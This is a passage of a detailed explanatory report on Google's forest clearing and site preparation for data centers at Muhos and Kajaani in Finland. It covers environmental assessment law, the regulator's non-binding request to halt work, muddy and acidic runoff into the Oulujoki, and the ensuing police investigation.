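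LVV cited no Finnish court ruling on preparatory work in its announcement, and Google cited none in the parts of its reply that STT published. The question has not gone to court in this dispute either. Google suspended the work when LVV asked, so LVV did not need to issue a binding order that Tuike could appeal.

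## Cutting trees as forestry and cutting trees to build

In September, Google spokesperson Michiel Sallaets initially defended the felling at Muhos and Kajaani by saying that the company had felled trees on its own land in full compliance with the Forest Act, according to an STT story in the newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus. He may well have been right about that Act, but Google was felling trees to make room for data centers, which Finnish law treats differently from felling to grow new forest.

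### How much forest Google felled

Google confirmed to Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, that it had felled trees on 330 hectares at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani, according to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026). These are the firmest figures available because they come from Google.

The tree counts are much rougher. On 22 October The Guardian published an estimate of 250,000 trees at Muhos. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google Finland cleared about 250,000 trees for a planned data centre*, reported the figure without saying who had made the estimate. For the Kajaani site at Otanmäki, Mari Annala, an ecologist with the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, estimated about 150,000 trees.

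| | Muhos | Kajaani (Otanmäki) |
|---|---|---|
| Felled area | 330 hectares | just under 200 hectares |
| Share of the project area | about 58 percent | just under half |
| Estimated trees felled | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Trees per hectare | about 760 | slightly over 750 |

Two separate forests are unlikely to have almost the same density. The most likely explanation is that someone multiplied the felled area by a standard figure of about 750 trees per hectare, which gives 247,500 trees for Muhos and 150,000 for 200 hectares at Kajaani. Annala may have made both estimates, but that is a guess.

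A density of 750 trees per hectare is believable for a grown commercial forest in Finland. Owners commonly start a pine stand with 2,000 or more seedlings per hectare, then thin it to roughly 1,000 trees and later to several hundred. A young, unthinned stand would hold far more. The figure of 250,000 trees is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it could easily be wrong by tens of thousands.

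The area felled matters more than the number of trees, because the project list sets a limit of 200 hectares for permanently altered forest. Muhos is well over that limit. In September LVV still had to check whether the felling at Otanmäki exceeded it, and the figure Google gave later is just below it. The Kajaani project would need an assessment anyway because of its backup generators, but Google has a stronger argument there than at Muhos that the felling alone did not require one.

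### What the Forest Act requires

The 1996 Forest Act relies mainly on notices. Before commercial felling, the landowner files a forest use declaration with the Finnish Forest Centre, normally at least ten days ahead, giving the location and type of felling. The Forest Centre can intervene if the plan would break the Act, for example by damaging the surroundings of a natural spring. If it does not intervene, the owner can start without a permit, but this does not count as approval under any other law.

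The owner's heavier duty is to replace the forest after clear-felling it. The owner must get a new stand growing by planting, sowing or leaving seed trees, and has only a few years to do the necessary work. Until the new trees grow, the clearcut can look as bare as a building site.

An owner may also fell trees because the land will stop being forest. The owner still files a declaration but gives a change of land use as the reason. The duty to regenerate the forest then no longer applies, since planting seedlings where a server hall is being built would be pointless. If the owner later dropped the building plan, leaving the land bare would be hard to justify.

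The declarations made under forest law for Google's sites were for land use change felling. The Forest Centre received one for Otanmäki in January 2026, about two months before the felling began. At Muhos, the declared area was more than 300 hectares. Because the declarations described the felling as clearing land for another use, it is hard to defend as ordinary forestry.

Sallaets also told STT that Google would donate any profits from selective harvesting to local projects. Google had used "selective harvesting" to refer to restoring land next to the sites, and the phrase poorly describes clearing 330 hectares and stripping the topsoil.

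Google has a narrower defense, which is closer to what it told LVV. In its reply of 14 October, it wrote that it had believed it could lawfully fell the trees and prepare the ground before the EIA was finished. It relied on its forest use declarations and on section 109 of the Building Act, according to Demokraatti's *Näin Google selittää hakkuitaan viranomaisille* (2026). Tuike had already told LVV on 25 September that the work needed no permit, as Stanciuc reported. Google needs both the declarations and section 109 for this defense, because a forest use declaration covers cutting trees but not building site roads or stripping soil for construction.

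### When felling needs a permit

Whether an owner needs a permit to fell trees depends largely on zoning. The Building Act, in force since January 2025, requires a landscape work permit (*maisematyölupa*) from the municipality for felling or earthmoving that changes the landscape in certain areas. These include areas with a detailed plan, areas under a building ban while the municipality draws up such a plan, and areas where a broader general plan requires the permit. The owner does not need one for minor work, work necessary to carry out the plan, or work covered by an existing building permit.

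At a site like Muhos, the owner can fell unzoned forest after filing a declaration, as long as no building ban applies. Once the municipality has adopted a detailed plan for a data center, the owner can argue that clearing the plot is necessary to carry out the plan. The landscape work permit matters most between those two stages, if the municipality has imposed a building ban. Tuike may therefore have been right that the felling needed no permit, depending on how each parcel was zoned when the work began.

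If the felling had required a landscape work permit for the data center, the municipality would arguably have had to wait for the EIA to finish before deciding whether to grant it. A forest use declaration involves no such permit decision. By felling under the Forest Act, Tuike avoided the step at which an unfinished EIA normally stops a developer, whether or not it chose that route for this reason.

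### The authorities' reply

Finnish authorities responded to the forestry defense that separate legislation governs EIA requirements, according to Xinhua. This argument is convincing but limited. Obeying one law does not excuse a landowner from breaking another. For example, filing a forest use declaration with the Forest Centre would not have allowed Tuike to destroy the moor frog's breeding place at Muhos, because the Nature Conservation Act still protects it.

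The reply shows that a valid declaration does not make the felling lawful in every respect. It does not show that the EIA Act barred Tuike from starting before the assessment was finished. That depends on how broadly one reads the Act.

The entry on the project list applies only when more than 200 hectares of forest are permanently altered, and Google could still deny that its changes were permanent. Stanciuc reported that Google told The Guardian it planned to plant trees on 130 hectares at Muhos, which conservationists called too little. If all the planting takes place within the cleared area, about 200 hectares would remain without trees, which matches the entry's threshold, though this may be a coincidence.

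The argument would be weak in any case. Google announced the planting after LVV had stopped the work, and the declared purpose of the felling was to change how the land was used. If a promise to replant could retroactively remove the need for an assessment, a developer could clear any forest first and decide later how much to replant. The backup generators would also stay on the project list even if Google planted 130 hectares.

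### Clearing a path for a power line

In 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a less clear case, *Prenninger* (C-329/17), about an overhead power line in Upper Austria whose builder had to clear a path through forest. Under the EU directive on environmental assessment, member states must decide, case by case or by setting thresholds, when "deforestation for the purposes of conversion to another type of land use" needs an EIA. The Austrian court asked whether clearing the path counted as such deforestation.

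The Court held that clearing a path to build and operate a power line is deforestation for another land use. There was room for doubt, because the strip could still be called a forest. The ground under a power line keeps its soil, and bushes and low trees can grow there as long as they stay clear of the wires.

Muhos is an easier case because Tuike planned to build on the land and had already removed topsoil, so much less of the forest would remain than under a power line. The ruling also makes it hard to treat the felling as forestry, separate from the planned construction, because the Court considered what the cleared land was for.

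The directive allows national thresholds, and Finland has set one at 200 hectares, so not every hectare felled for building needs an EIA. The Court was also deciding what kind of project the clearing was, not when a developer may start work. *Prenninger* therefore helps to show that the felling at Muhos was not ordinary forestry, but it does not settle whether Tuike broke Finnish law by starting in March.

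### Who knew about the felling

Google told LVV that the company and its local planning and zoning advisers had understood from "active discussions" with the competent authorities that the work was allowed. Demokraatti noted that Google said little in its reply about the felling or the process leading up to it. The known dates give little support to Google's position.

The Forest Centre knew about the Otanmäki plan from January and could see from the declaration that the land would leave forestry. But it supervises compliance with the Forest Act and cannot exempt anyone from an EIA. Passing every declaration of land use change above 200 hectares to LVV would be a sensible precaution. At Muhos, doing so could have raised the issue before the felling reached its full extent.

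Google says felling began at both sites in early March, about three months before building control in Muhos gave its confirmation in June. The confirmation therefore can't explain why the felling started. At most, it could have encouraged Tuike to continue.

The municipalities knew that work was under way by the summer. On 12 August, Muhos municipal manager Kimmo Hinno wrote to the technical director about stormwater problems at the Google site (Uusitalo, 2026, *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa*). Kajaani had dealt with Tuike's blasting plans six days earlier. Neither fact shows that a municipality approved felling without an EIA.

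LVV and Muhos have since disagreed about who should have acted. When LVV began asking questions in September, its unit head Sari Myllyoja said municipalities have their own responsibility to check whether such projects are feasible and lawful, Demokraatti reported. A month later, the chair of the Muhos municipal council said LVV's conduct looked odd (Salmela, 2026, *Näin Muhoksen kunnan johto kommentoi Google-kohua päivittyvässä haastatteluseurannassa*).

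LVV is also open to some criticism. It knew in May that Tuike planned to fell a large area, because its reply to the company cited the size, but it did not ask Tuike to stop until October. It is unclear whether LVV knew then that the felling had already begun. Either way, a follow-up question in May could have saved some of the forest, since satellite data showed felling at Muhos until August.

### What Tuike asked for in April

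LVV had mentioned the felling area because of a request Tuike made in April 2026. Several news stories called this a request for an exemption, which made it look as if the company had acknowledged that it had to do an EIA, failed to avoid it and felled the forest anyway.

Demokraatti, in a story from STT on 28 September, more accurately called it a request for a screening decision, in which authorities rule case by case on projects outside the project list. An exemption would release a project from a duty that already applies to it, which the EU directive allows only in exceptional cases.

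On the same day, Kaleva ran a story based on Helsingin Sanomat's reporting (Peltonen, 2026, in *HS*), with a headline wrongly saying that Google had sought an exemption for the felling at Muhos. STT described the request correctly at first, but made the same mistake on 6 November and corrected it on 25 November.

The stories also differ on which permits the request concerned. In September STT wrote that Tuike wanted the authorities to be able to decide on permits for its investment without waiting for the EIA, while the correction refers to permit decisions for the felling. The September wording makes more sense, because felling under the Forest Act normally requires a declaration, not a permit.

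It is still strange that Tuike asked whether it needed an assessment, because it had filed its assessment programme for Muhos seven months earlier and the planned generators had already put the project on the list. One possible but speculative explanation is that Tuike wanted LVV to consider a smaller first phase separately. The programme covers nine buildings, but the two that STT reported might need less than 300 megawatts of generator fuel power and so fall outside that entry on the list.

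LVV's answer in May cited the size of the felling area as a reason for the normal procedure, so LVV was already treating the felling as part of the data center project. After that, Tuike could disagree with LVV but could hardly say it had not known LVV's view.

Uusitalo reported that documents STT obtained through an information request show that people at Google worried that following the authorities' guidance might delay the project. That worry fits the purpose of the April request. It shows that the company felt pressed for time, but not that it knew the felling was unlawful.

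### Allegations of illegal felling

The Finnish Association for Nature Conservation took the matter to LVV in September and demanded that work at Muhos stop until the EIA was complete. Its chair, Hanna Halmeenpää, called the case unprecedented in Finland. She accused Tuike of either gross incompetence or gross disregard for Finnish law, "or at worst both". Google denied acting illegally. Sallaets added that extensive nature surveys of the whole area ensured that valuable habitats were protected during the forest work.

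*Mari Annala epäilee, että Google on rikkonut jopa useita lakeja Muhoksella* (Salmela and Pekki, 2026) reports that Annala, who works for the association's North Ostrobothnia district, suspected Google of breaking several laws at Muhos. She also told The Guardian that the felling was unlawful and that Google therefore could not sell the wood to processing plants.

EU rules forbid companies from putting illegally harvested timber on the market, so Annala's point about the wood would matter if the felling was illegal. But no court had ruled on its legality by early December. LVV asked Tuike to stop but did not say in its announcement that the felling had been illegal. Even a breach of the EIA Act might not be enough to block a sale, because legality under the timber rules depends on laws that apply to harvesting, and Google could argue that it had followed the Forest Act.

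The association's best argument is that Google knew what the process required. Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto's *Googlen datakeskussotkujen pyykkiä pestään vielä pitkään* (2026) says that the company identified the necessary permits and statements early and then failed to follow those procedures. Tuike's June 2025 assessment programme for Kajaani supports this. The company wrote there that the study of effects has to come first, which makes it hard to claim that it was confused about the rule in March 2026.

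### The apology

In interviews with Yle, Helsingin Sanomat and MTV on 13 October, Antti Järvinen, Google's country manager for Finland, apologized and admitted that the company had made mistakes, according to Demokraatti's *Mediat* (2026). "I am extremely sorry that we are in this situation," he told Yle. He had given hardly any interviews about the felling until then.

Järvinen told MTV that Google had acted on its best understanding of the law and that the company alone was responsible. He did not admit that the felling had been illegal. A month earlier, Google had insisted that everything complied with the Forest Act.

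Google's formal reply to LVV, submitted the next day, put more weight on other people's advice. The two statements do not contradict each other, because Google can take responsibility for a decision and still explain who influenced it. But if the authorities' advice is part of its defense, Google needs to show who told it before March that it could fell the forest without waiting for the assessment. The June confirmation from Muhos came too late to show this, and LVV's answer in May suggested that Google did have to wait.

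## A request to stop and the powers behind it

LVV had no binding order in place when Google stopped work in October. Neither of the letters it had sent Tuike on 6 October created a legal duty. Whether Tuike had to stop depended on whether the EIA Act already barred the work, as LVV believed it did.

In a *kehotus*, a supervisory authority writes to someone it thinks is breaking the law and asks them to put things right by a certain date. The authority explains what it thinks is wrong and usually what it may do next. "Request" is the closest English word for the legal force of a *kehotus*, although it sounds milder than the Finnish, while "order" has the right tone but overstates the force.

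Finnish reporters also blurred the difference between a request and an order. The headline of Demokraatti's *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa* (2026) means that the authority stopped the sites, but in the article's first sentence LVV only urges Tuike to suspend work. A week later, Kallio wrote that LVV had ordered Google to stop. This loose wording does little harm to readers who only want to know whether work has stopped, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether Google could legally restart or whether a court has approved LVV's reading of the Act.

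### Requests, orders, fines and injunctions

| Measure | Who decides | Binding? | What follows if the company ignores it | Used to stop the preparatory work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request (*kehotus*) | LVV | No | LVV considers compulsion | Yes |
| Prohibition or order to correct | LVV | Yes | LVV carries out the threat attached to it | No |
| Conditional fine (*uhkasakko*) | LVV | Yes, as part of an order | LVV can order the company to pay | No |
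| Court injunction | A judge | Yes | The court can impose penalties | No |

The measures in the second and third rows result from administrative compulsion (*hallintopakko*). In this procedure, LVV decides what the company must do or stop doing, and can attach a threat to make it comply.

Authorities usually back an order to stop with the threat of a conditional fine. Unlike a criminal fine, it is meant to change what the company does next, so a company that obeys pays nothing. If the company disobeys, the authority has to make a second decision ordering payment. Finnish law requires authorities to consider the company's ability to pay when setting the amount, so a fine for Google could be far larger than one for a local contractor.

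A court issues an injunction, normally at the request of a party to a lawsuit. For example, on 29 May 2026 Judge Patrick Biren issued a temporary restraining order against work on a planned Google data center covering nearly 500 acres (about 200 hectares) near Pine Island, Minnesota, according to SUD.UA's *Court Suspends Construction of Google's Giant Data Center in the USA* (2026), which relayed a report in The Minnesota Star Tribune. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy had sued, arguing that the city had used a simplified review that did not fully consider the effects. The developer, Ryan Cos., had planned to start building in July and told the court that the delay could cost it up to $5 million. The judge's order was binding and came before construction began, whereas LVV's request was voluntary and came after Google had felled more than 500 hectares. But the order was only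 meant to keep things as they were during the lawsuit, and it is unclear how long it lasted.

### What section 32 allows

The 2017 wording of section 32(2), on which LVV based both requests, gives the authority a supervisory task but no power to forbid anything.

An authority with a general duty to supervise a law can tell a developer that it thinks the developer is breaking that law, and ask it to stop. An order needs more than that duty, because Finland's constitution requires public authorities to have a basis in law for using public power, and a general duty to supervise is a weak basis for closing a building site.

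Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV) seems to have recognized this. It wrote in its announcement that if Tuike ignored the requests, it would consider compulsion under either the EIA Act or "applicable special legislation" (another law that fits the case). It did not threaten to enforce section 32 itself.

The most obvious basis for a halt under the EIA Act is section 35, which gives the power to stop projects that need no permit. It may not apply at Muhos, because LVV treats the clearing as part of the data center project, and a data center needs permits. The case for using section 35 is much stronger if the clearing is a separate project, since Tuike itself insisted that the work needed no permit. But LVV would then have to show that the clearing required an assessment by itself. It could probably do so at Muhos under the 200-hectare limit on the project list, but not so easily at Kajaani.

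LVV could answer that section 35 is meant for work that no permit authority would otherwise stop, which fits what happened at Muhos. A court might well agree, but LVV would still have been taking a real legal risk, and Google could afford to contest the point.

Other environmental laws give LVV clearer powers over narrower matters. One example is section 126 of the Nature Conservation Act, which LVV describes in an unrelated decision of 13 May 2026 (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026). If someone breaks that Act, LVV can forbid them to continue and order them to undo the damage by a deadline. It can back the order with a fine, or with a threat to suspend the activity or have the repairs done at the offender's expense. The offender must obey even while appealing, unless the appeal body decides otherwise.

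LVV could use this power if, for example, Tuike destroyed the moor frog's breeding place, but not simply because Tuike had started work before its EIA was finished.

### The steps and the right to appeal

| Step | Date | What it asked of Tuike | Could Tuike appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 18 September | Explain the work at both sites | No |
| Request and hearing | 6 October | Reply by 14 October; stop immediately, and by 23 October at the latest | No |
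| Binding decision, with or without a conditional fine | Not reached | Obey the decision | Yes, to an administrative court |
| Order to pay the fine | Not reached | Pay | Yes, separately |

The last column follows the general rules of Finnish administrative law, under which people can appeal a decision that settles a matter. Inquiries and requests don't settle a matter, so they can't be appealed. A company that receives a binding decision normally has 30 days to appeal to an administrative court. It can then ask the Supreme Administrative Court for leave to appeal. Whether the company must comply in the meantime depends on the law the decision is based on.

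If Tuike thought LVV was wrong in October, it could say so in its written explanation. To take the question to court, it would have had to keep working, wait for a binding decision and appeal it. Few companies would want to do this while the police, the press and the permit authorities were watching. Tuike could also have complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees how authorities behave but cannot cancel a request.

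An association that opposed the project and found the request too weak also had no decision to appeal. If LVV had issued a binding decision, the association's right to appeal it as too mild would have depended on which law LVV had used.

If LVV had answered Tuike's April request with a formal ruling that the project needed an EIA, Tuike could normally have appealed to a court then. LVV's reply that no ruling was needed was reasonable, given the backup generators, but it left the two sides without a formal decision to contest.

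### Why LVV asked before it ordered

Lupa- ja valvontavirasto wrote that it first aims for the operator to correct the situation voluntarily, and that it therefore sent a request and gave Tuike a chance to be heard before any compulsion. It did not explain why it prefers this approach.

One possible explanation for the request is that LVV could not have issued a binding decision much faster. Finnish authorities generally have to hear a company before deciding against it. The documents attached to LVV's announcement are each titled "request and hearing", so the same letter asked Tuike to stop and gave it a chance to respond. If Tuike had refused, LVV would already have completed the hearing. The deadlines fit this explanation. Tuike's response was due nine days before the last date for stopping, so LVV would have known by 14 October whether it needed to prepare a binding decision.

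Asking first also avoided a court test of the weak points in LVV's legal position. An appeal over section 35 could have taken many months, and if a court had suspended LVV's decision meanwhile, Tuike might have finished preparing the ground before the judges considered the main question.

The approach also had risks. LVV told Tuike to stop "immediately" but gave it 17 days to do so, and an operator with heavy machinery on site could have used that time to finish the most urgent earthworks. LVV also had little reason to trust a company that had continued felling after the agency's reply in May. The request did work, probably faster than a contested order would have.

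### What happened at the sites

Work at Muhos appeared to be continuing on the morning after the request. Koskela (2026), in *Kävimme Muhoksella katsomassa, mitä Googlen työmaalla tehdään päivä keskeytyskehotuksen jälkeen*, described heavy vehicles constantly driving in and out along a soft, muddy gravel road. Someone in work clothes stood at the gate of the fenced site, with a huge, treeless and waterlogged area behind them. The newspaper Lapin Kansa ran the story under a headline meaning that the truck rally was continuing.

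The traffic is weak evidence that Google was defying LVV. The deadline for stopping was still more than two weeks away, and a site this large takes time to shut down. Trucks may have been taking equipment away, and someone watching from the gate would not necessarily have known.

Google told reporters that it was following LVV's "assessment" that the preparatory work should stop. By using that word, which is even softer than "request", the company could stop without accepting that the law required it to.

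Koskela reported that Google first replied to LVV on 11 October, three days early, and reserved the right to continue "stabilization works" with LVV's permission. A company does not need permission to depart from a request, so in practice Google was treating the request as binding.

Google had a practical reason to ask, because a contractor can hardly keep soil and water on a bare site without digging or changing ditches, and LVV had told Tuike to stop ditching. If Google had gone ahead without asking, it would have done what LVV had just asked it not to do, even if its aim was to protect the river.

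Google later promised to wait for the finished assessments, but LVV could not enforce that promise as it could a binding order. If Google changed its mind in January, LVV would have to start using compulsion after all, with the same uncertainty about section 35.

But Google has strong reasons to keep its word. LVV will judge Google's EIA reports and also handles the environmental and water permits the data centers are likely to need. Restarting early would save a few months of groundwork but could put the whole investment at risk. These pressures probably explain Google's compliance better than the threat of a conditional fine.

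### LVV's follow-up in October and November

LVV made its next announcement on 22 October, the day before the deadline for stopping work. Google had already suspended the work by then. *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* (Koskela, 2026) reports that the agency told Tuike to deliver a detailed water management plan for Muhos by 5 November and said the project needed a permit under the Water Act. LVV also said it had asked the police to investigate the project.

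As before, LVV had not yet used compulsion, but it could demand the plan under threat of a conditional fine if Tuike failed to deliver it. The threat was more concrete than it had been on 6 October because LVV was asking for a specific document by a specific date, so it would be easy to tell whether Tuike had delivered it. On the day the plan was due, however, Rahko reported that LVV had given Tuike more time.

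On 24 November LVV answered the question Google had raised about stabilization six weeks earlier. It allowed the necessary water management works at Muhos because Tuike had described them in enough detail, Demokraatti reported.

LVV therefore changed the terms of the halt but never made it binding. In October, LVV had said that the project needed a Water Act permit. Accepting the plan did not give Tuike that permit, which the agency grants through a separate procedure.

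## Muddy water from the Muhos site and the criminal investigation

In the summer, rain began washing soil from the cleared land at Muhos into the Oulujoki, and new drainage ditches seemed to be making the water more acidic. The embankments that LVV allowed in November were a response to this. The police are now investigating the ditching and water management.

### How clearing and ditching muddy a river

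A forest keeps a lot of rain out of streams. The canopy catches some of it, which evaporates before reaching the ground, and roots draw up more during the growing season. After clear-felling, that water stays in the soil, so the water table rises and the next rain runs off sooner. Ten millimeters of rain on the 330 felled hectares is 33,000 cubic meters. If the trees would have caught a fifth of it, an extra 6,600 cubic meters now reaches the ground.

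Felling trees alone exposes fairly little soil, because moss, roots and cut branches still cover most of the ground. Earthmoving removes that cover. Raindrops then break up the bare surface, and heavy machines pack it down until water can hardly soak in. Ditches carry the water away faster, and the flow erodes the bed and banks of new ditches until plants take hold.

How far the soil travels depends largely on particle size. In still water, a small grain sinks at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter (Stokes' law), so a grain with a tenth of the diameter takes a hundred times as long to settle. The table gives approximate settling times for mineral grains in water at 5°C.

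| Particle | Diameter | Time to sink one meter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine sand | 0.1 mm | 3 minutes |
| Silt | 0.01 mm | 5 hours |
| Clay | 0.001 mm | 20 days |

A pond that holds water for a few hours therefore catches the sand and some of the silt, but clay passes through and can cloud the water far downstream. Peat is lighter than mineral soil, so it sinks more slowly than mineral grains of the same size. Fine particles also carry phosphorus. Nitrogen from decaying branches and roots mostly dissolves and washes out because no trees are left to take it up.

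Finnish researchers have studied these losses for decades. Near Nurmes in eastern Finland, they monitored brooks for years before and after crews logged and ditched the land around them. Marketta Ahtiainen and Pertti Huttunen reported in 1999 that the brooks carried more sediment and nutrients afterwards, and that a strip of uncut forest along the water reduced the losses. Studies of drained peatland tend to find the most sediment soon after crews dig or clean the ditches, especially where a ditch cuts through the peat into fine mineral soil.

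Results from ordinary clearcuts probably understate how much sediment a site like Muhos can lose. Foresters leave most of the topsoil in place and replant within a few years, whereas Tuike's contractors stripped topsoil and built roads.

Björn Klöve, professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu, said that the kind of soil the work exposes, where the water is led and what kind of water body receives it matter more than the muddiness itself (Aitoaho, 2026, *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet*). He added that a project this large needs special care with water, and that a developer can identify the runoff risks before earthworks begin.

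The Oulujoki can dilute a lot of dirty water. Its average flow near the mouth is about 250 cubic meters a second, so even if all 33,000 cubic meters from that wet day ran off within 24 hours, they would make up less than 0.2 percent of the river's flow. The ditches and brooks between the site and the river have far less water to dilute the runoff.

This fits the assessment of Anne Tolvanen of the Natural Resources Institute, who considered the effects local but wanted dams built and corrective work done immediately (Lilja 2026, *Juomavedessä ei todellakaan ole vikaa*). In the same article, the head of Oulu's water utility insisted that nothing was wrong with the drinking water, which the city takes from the Oulujoki downstream of Muhos.

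The fish farm at Montta may be more exposed. It raises salmon and trout to restock the river and the sea off Oulu, and takes its water from the basin above the Montta power plant, about 2.5 kilometers southwest of the site. Fine sediment can smother fish eggs and irritate gills, and acid water can make metals more toxic to fish. How much sediment and acid water reaches the farm depends on where the site's ditches meet the river and how much the water has cleared by then.

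### The ground at Muhos

Most of the soil is sandy till, according to the Geological Survey of Finland's comment on Tuike's assessment programme, published in Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *Kooste Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankeen ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta saapuneista lausunnoista ja mielipiteistä* (2025). Till is an unsorted mixture left by a glacier. Its sand soon settles in water, but it usually also contains silt and some clay, which would explain cloudy water in the river.

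The site also lies near an area of acid sulfate soils, mostly old seabed sediments that turn acidic when they dry out. The Survey thought these soils were unlikely to occur in the till and slightly more likely to occur in small patches of sand, most of which are former beaches.

Black shale is a greater concern. The Survey had inferred the belt in the middle of the site from an electromagnetic map, and warned that the till might also contain sulfur from the shale. If so, crews could cause acid runoff by digging soil, even without reaching bedrock.

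Inferring shale from a map is normal practice. *Opas mustaliuskeiden ympäristövaikutusten arviointiin ja hallintaan* (Loukola-Ruskeeniemi, Auri and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Survey mapped Finland's black shale mainly by geophysical methods, because soil covers most of the bedrock, and supplemented this with drill core samples. Such a map shows a developer where to look, but finding out how deep the shale lies and how much sulfur the soil above it contains requires sampling.

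The acid forms when sulfides in the shale oxidize. The Oulu region's environmental office warned that digging ditches, construction or a falling water table can start the process. Pyrite, a common iron sulfide, can yield two molecules of acid per iron atom. Each one-unit drop in pH is a tenfold increase in acidity.

Tuike's programme did not include the studies the office considered essential. The office also wrote that anyone piling up high-sulfur shale would need an environmental permit. The company received the full comments, so it had a written warning about acid runoff months before the felling began.

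In October 2026, LVV said Tuike's monitoring results already showed changes pointing to acidification, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Pauses Major Google Data-Center Site Preparation, Orders Muhos Water Plan*. Uusitalo reported that LVV attributed the changes to ditching and other digging and drainage at the site.

News coverage gave no pH values for these results and no turbidity or sediment readings for the muddy water, so the scale of the change is hard to judge. Because water from Finnish peatland is often naturally acidic, one low pH reading would prove little. Comparing the results with samples from the same ditches before March 2026, or from similar land just outside the site, would be much more informative.

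### From the August warnings to the water plan

Late summer was wet, and someone at the Google site asked the municipality for help. On 12 August, Muhos's manager, Kimmo Hinno, passed the message to its technical director, Mikko Kari. Hinno wrote that the site was having some trouble with stormwater after the rain, and that the municipality was presumably responsible for directing the water safely out of the area. STT obtained the email through an information request, and Uusitalo quoted it in November. Demokraatti reported that Kari told STT he had trusted the developer to plan and carry out the work properly.

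No one seems to have clearly settled who was responsible for the water. Hinno's view makes sense for a town street, where the aim is to get clean rainwater into a drain, but draining a stripped site faster can wash more soil into the river.

LVV also received a report in August that water containing solid matter was flowing from the site into the Oulujoki, and it required Tuike to provide its ditching plans and an account of its water management. The agency therefore knew of a problem with the groundwork more than two weeks before 18 September, when it asked about the preparatory work. The public heard about the muddy water only later in the autumn.

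Also on 18 September, Tuike told LVV about roughly nine kilometers of new ditches, most of which it had already dug, EconoTimes reported. LVV said Tuike should have notified it at least 60 days before starting. A notice filed on 18 September would have allowed digging to begin on 17 November at the earliest. LVV's view that the drainage also needed a permit was more serious, because the Water Act requires one for ditching that may pollute a water area.

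The nine kilometers of ditches at Muhos are a concern because they drain bare soil near black shale and some of the water ends up in the Oulujoki. Their length alone is not unusual, as foresters dig far denser networks. With ditches 40 meters apart, an ordinary drained peatland forest has about 250 meters of ditch per hectare, so nine kilometers would drain only 36 hectares.

By 22 October LVV had examined Tuike's ditching notice and found its methods inadequate. According to Demokraatti, the methods did not show with enough certainty that the company could prevent and control the effects on water. The plan LVV wanted by 5 November had to include independent water monitoring. LVV also asked which maintenance and protective work the sites might need during the halt, and what had happened to the moor frog's breeding and resting place at Muhos.

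Rahko reported that when Tuike asked for more time, LVV agreed that the plan was demanding and that the company needed to prepare it carefully. This was reasonable, since LVV had just rejected the company's previous methods as too uncertain, but it meant a longer wait for proper protection while the autumn rain continued.

When LVV accepted the necessary embankments on 24 November, it also required a certified sampler to take the water samples, Demokraatti reported. LVV recommended that Tuike use results from automatic measuring stations in its reports.

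Continuous measurements would be especially useful here because much of the sediment moves during a few hours of heavy rain. Even a properly taken sample may show fairly clear water two days later. Certified sampling makes individual results more reliable, but it can still miss those hours.

### Why a complete stop could make matters worse

Stopping work, as LVV requested in October, would keep contractors from exposing more soil, but the soil they had already exposed would continue to erode. In November, Demokraatti noted that autumn rain had increased the amount of muddy water at the site since September. Holding that water back required some of the work that LVV had asked Tuike to stop.

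Measures against mud can conflict with measures against acid. A deep settling pond catches sediment, but digging it may expose more sulfides to the air. Draining the ground makes it easier for machines to work but lets oxygen reach deeper soil. Keeping sulfide-bearing soil wet slows acid production, although the water then needs somewhere to go during heavy rain. A useful plan has to deal with both problems and show exactly where crews will dig.

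LVV also had to make sure that construction did not continue under the label of "water management." An embankment that protects the river may later support a road or mark the edge of a building plot. One test of whether a structure is necessary is whether the site would still need it if Google abandoned the data center. The site would still need a bank that slows muddy water, but not a wide, level platform designed for later buildings.

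Seven weeks passed between LVV's request and its decision to accept the works. LVV could have shortened that time by including a narrow exception for urgent river protection in its October letter. Google asked about stabilization on 11 October, and Tolvanen publicly called for dams four days later. But LVV had good reason not to let Tuike choose the measures alone, since poorly planned ditching had probably contributed to the muddy water. A small set of emergency works under LVV's supervision, followed by the full plan, would have been a better compromise.

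The main test will come in April and May, when months of snow in northern Finland usually melt within a few weeks. The ground may still be partly frozen then and unable to absorb much water. The halt is likely to last until about that time, so Tuike needs to have the embankments working before the thaw.

### How the police became involved

The Oulu police began looking into the preparatory work almost as soon as LVV asked Tuike to stop. On 7 October, Kaleva's *IL* (2026) relayed a report from the newspaper Iltalehti that police had started a preliminary inquiry (*esiselvitys*). Police use such an inquiry to decide whether there is reason to suspect an offence. If there is, they open a criminal investigation (*esitutkinta*) to collect evidence and question people. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges.

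A week later the police had two requests for an investigation. *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta* (Kemppainen, 2026) reports that the police were considering impairment of the environment among other possible offences. LVV announced its own request on 22 October but kept the details confidential.

By the next day there were three requests for investigation, all concerning Tuike. *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta nyt kolme tutkintapyyntöä, joista ainakin yksi koskee vesilain rikkomista* (Koskela, 2026) reported that two came from private individuals and that at least one concerned a breach of the Water Act. It also reported that the preliminary inquiry would start the following week, although Iltalehti had reported it as under way on 7 October. The reports do not make clear whether police planned a separate review of LVV's new request.

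The police announced the criminal investigation on 29 October. They had opened it that week based on LVV's request (Rahko, 2026, *Poliisi aloittaa rikostutkinnan Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta*). By then they had five requests, which they are handling in one investigation. Their preliminary information pointed to shortcomings and unclear points in the ditching and water management. Because the case is large, they expect a long investigation and aim to finish during 2027, Demokraatti reported.

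English-language reports sometimes use a different translation for the offence *ympäristön turmeleminen*. Telecompaper's *Finnish police probe potential environmental degradation at Google data centre project site*, for example, uses "environmental degradation".

The opening of an investigation means that police see reason to suspect an offence, not that anyone is guilty.

### How the criminal case differs from the halt

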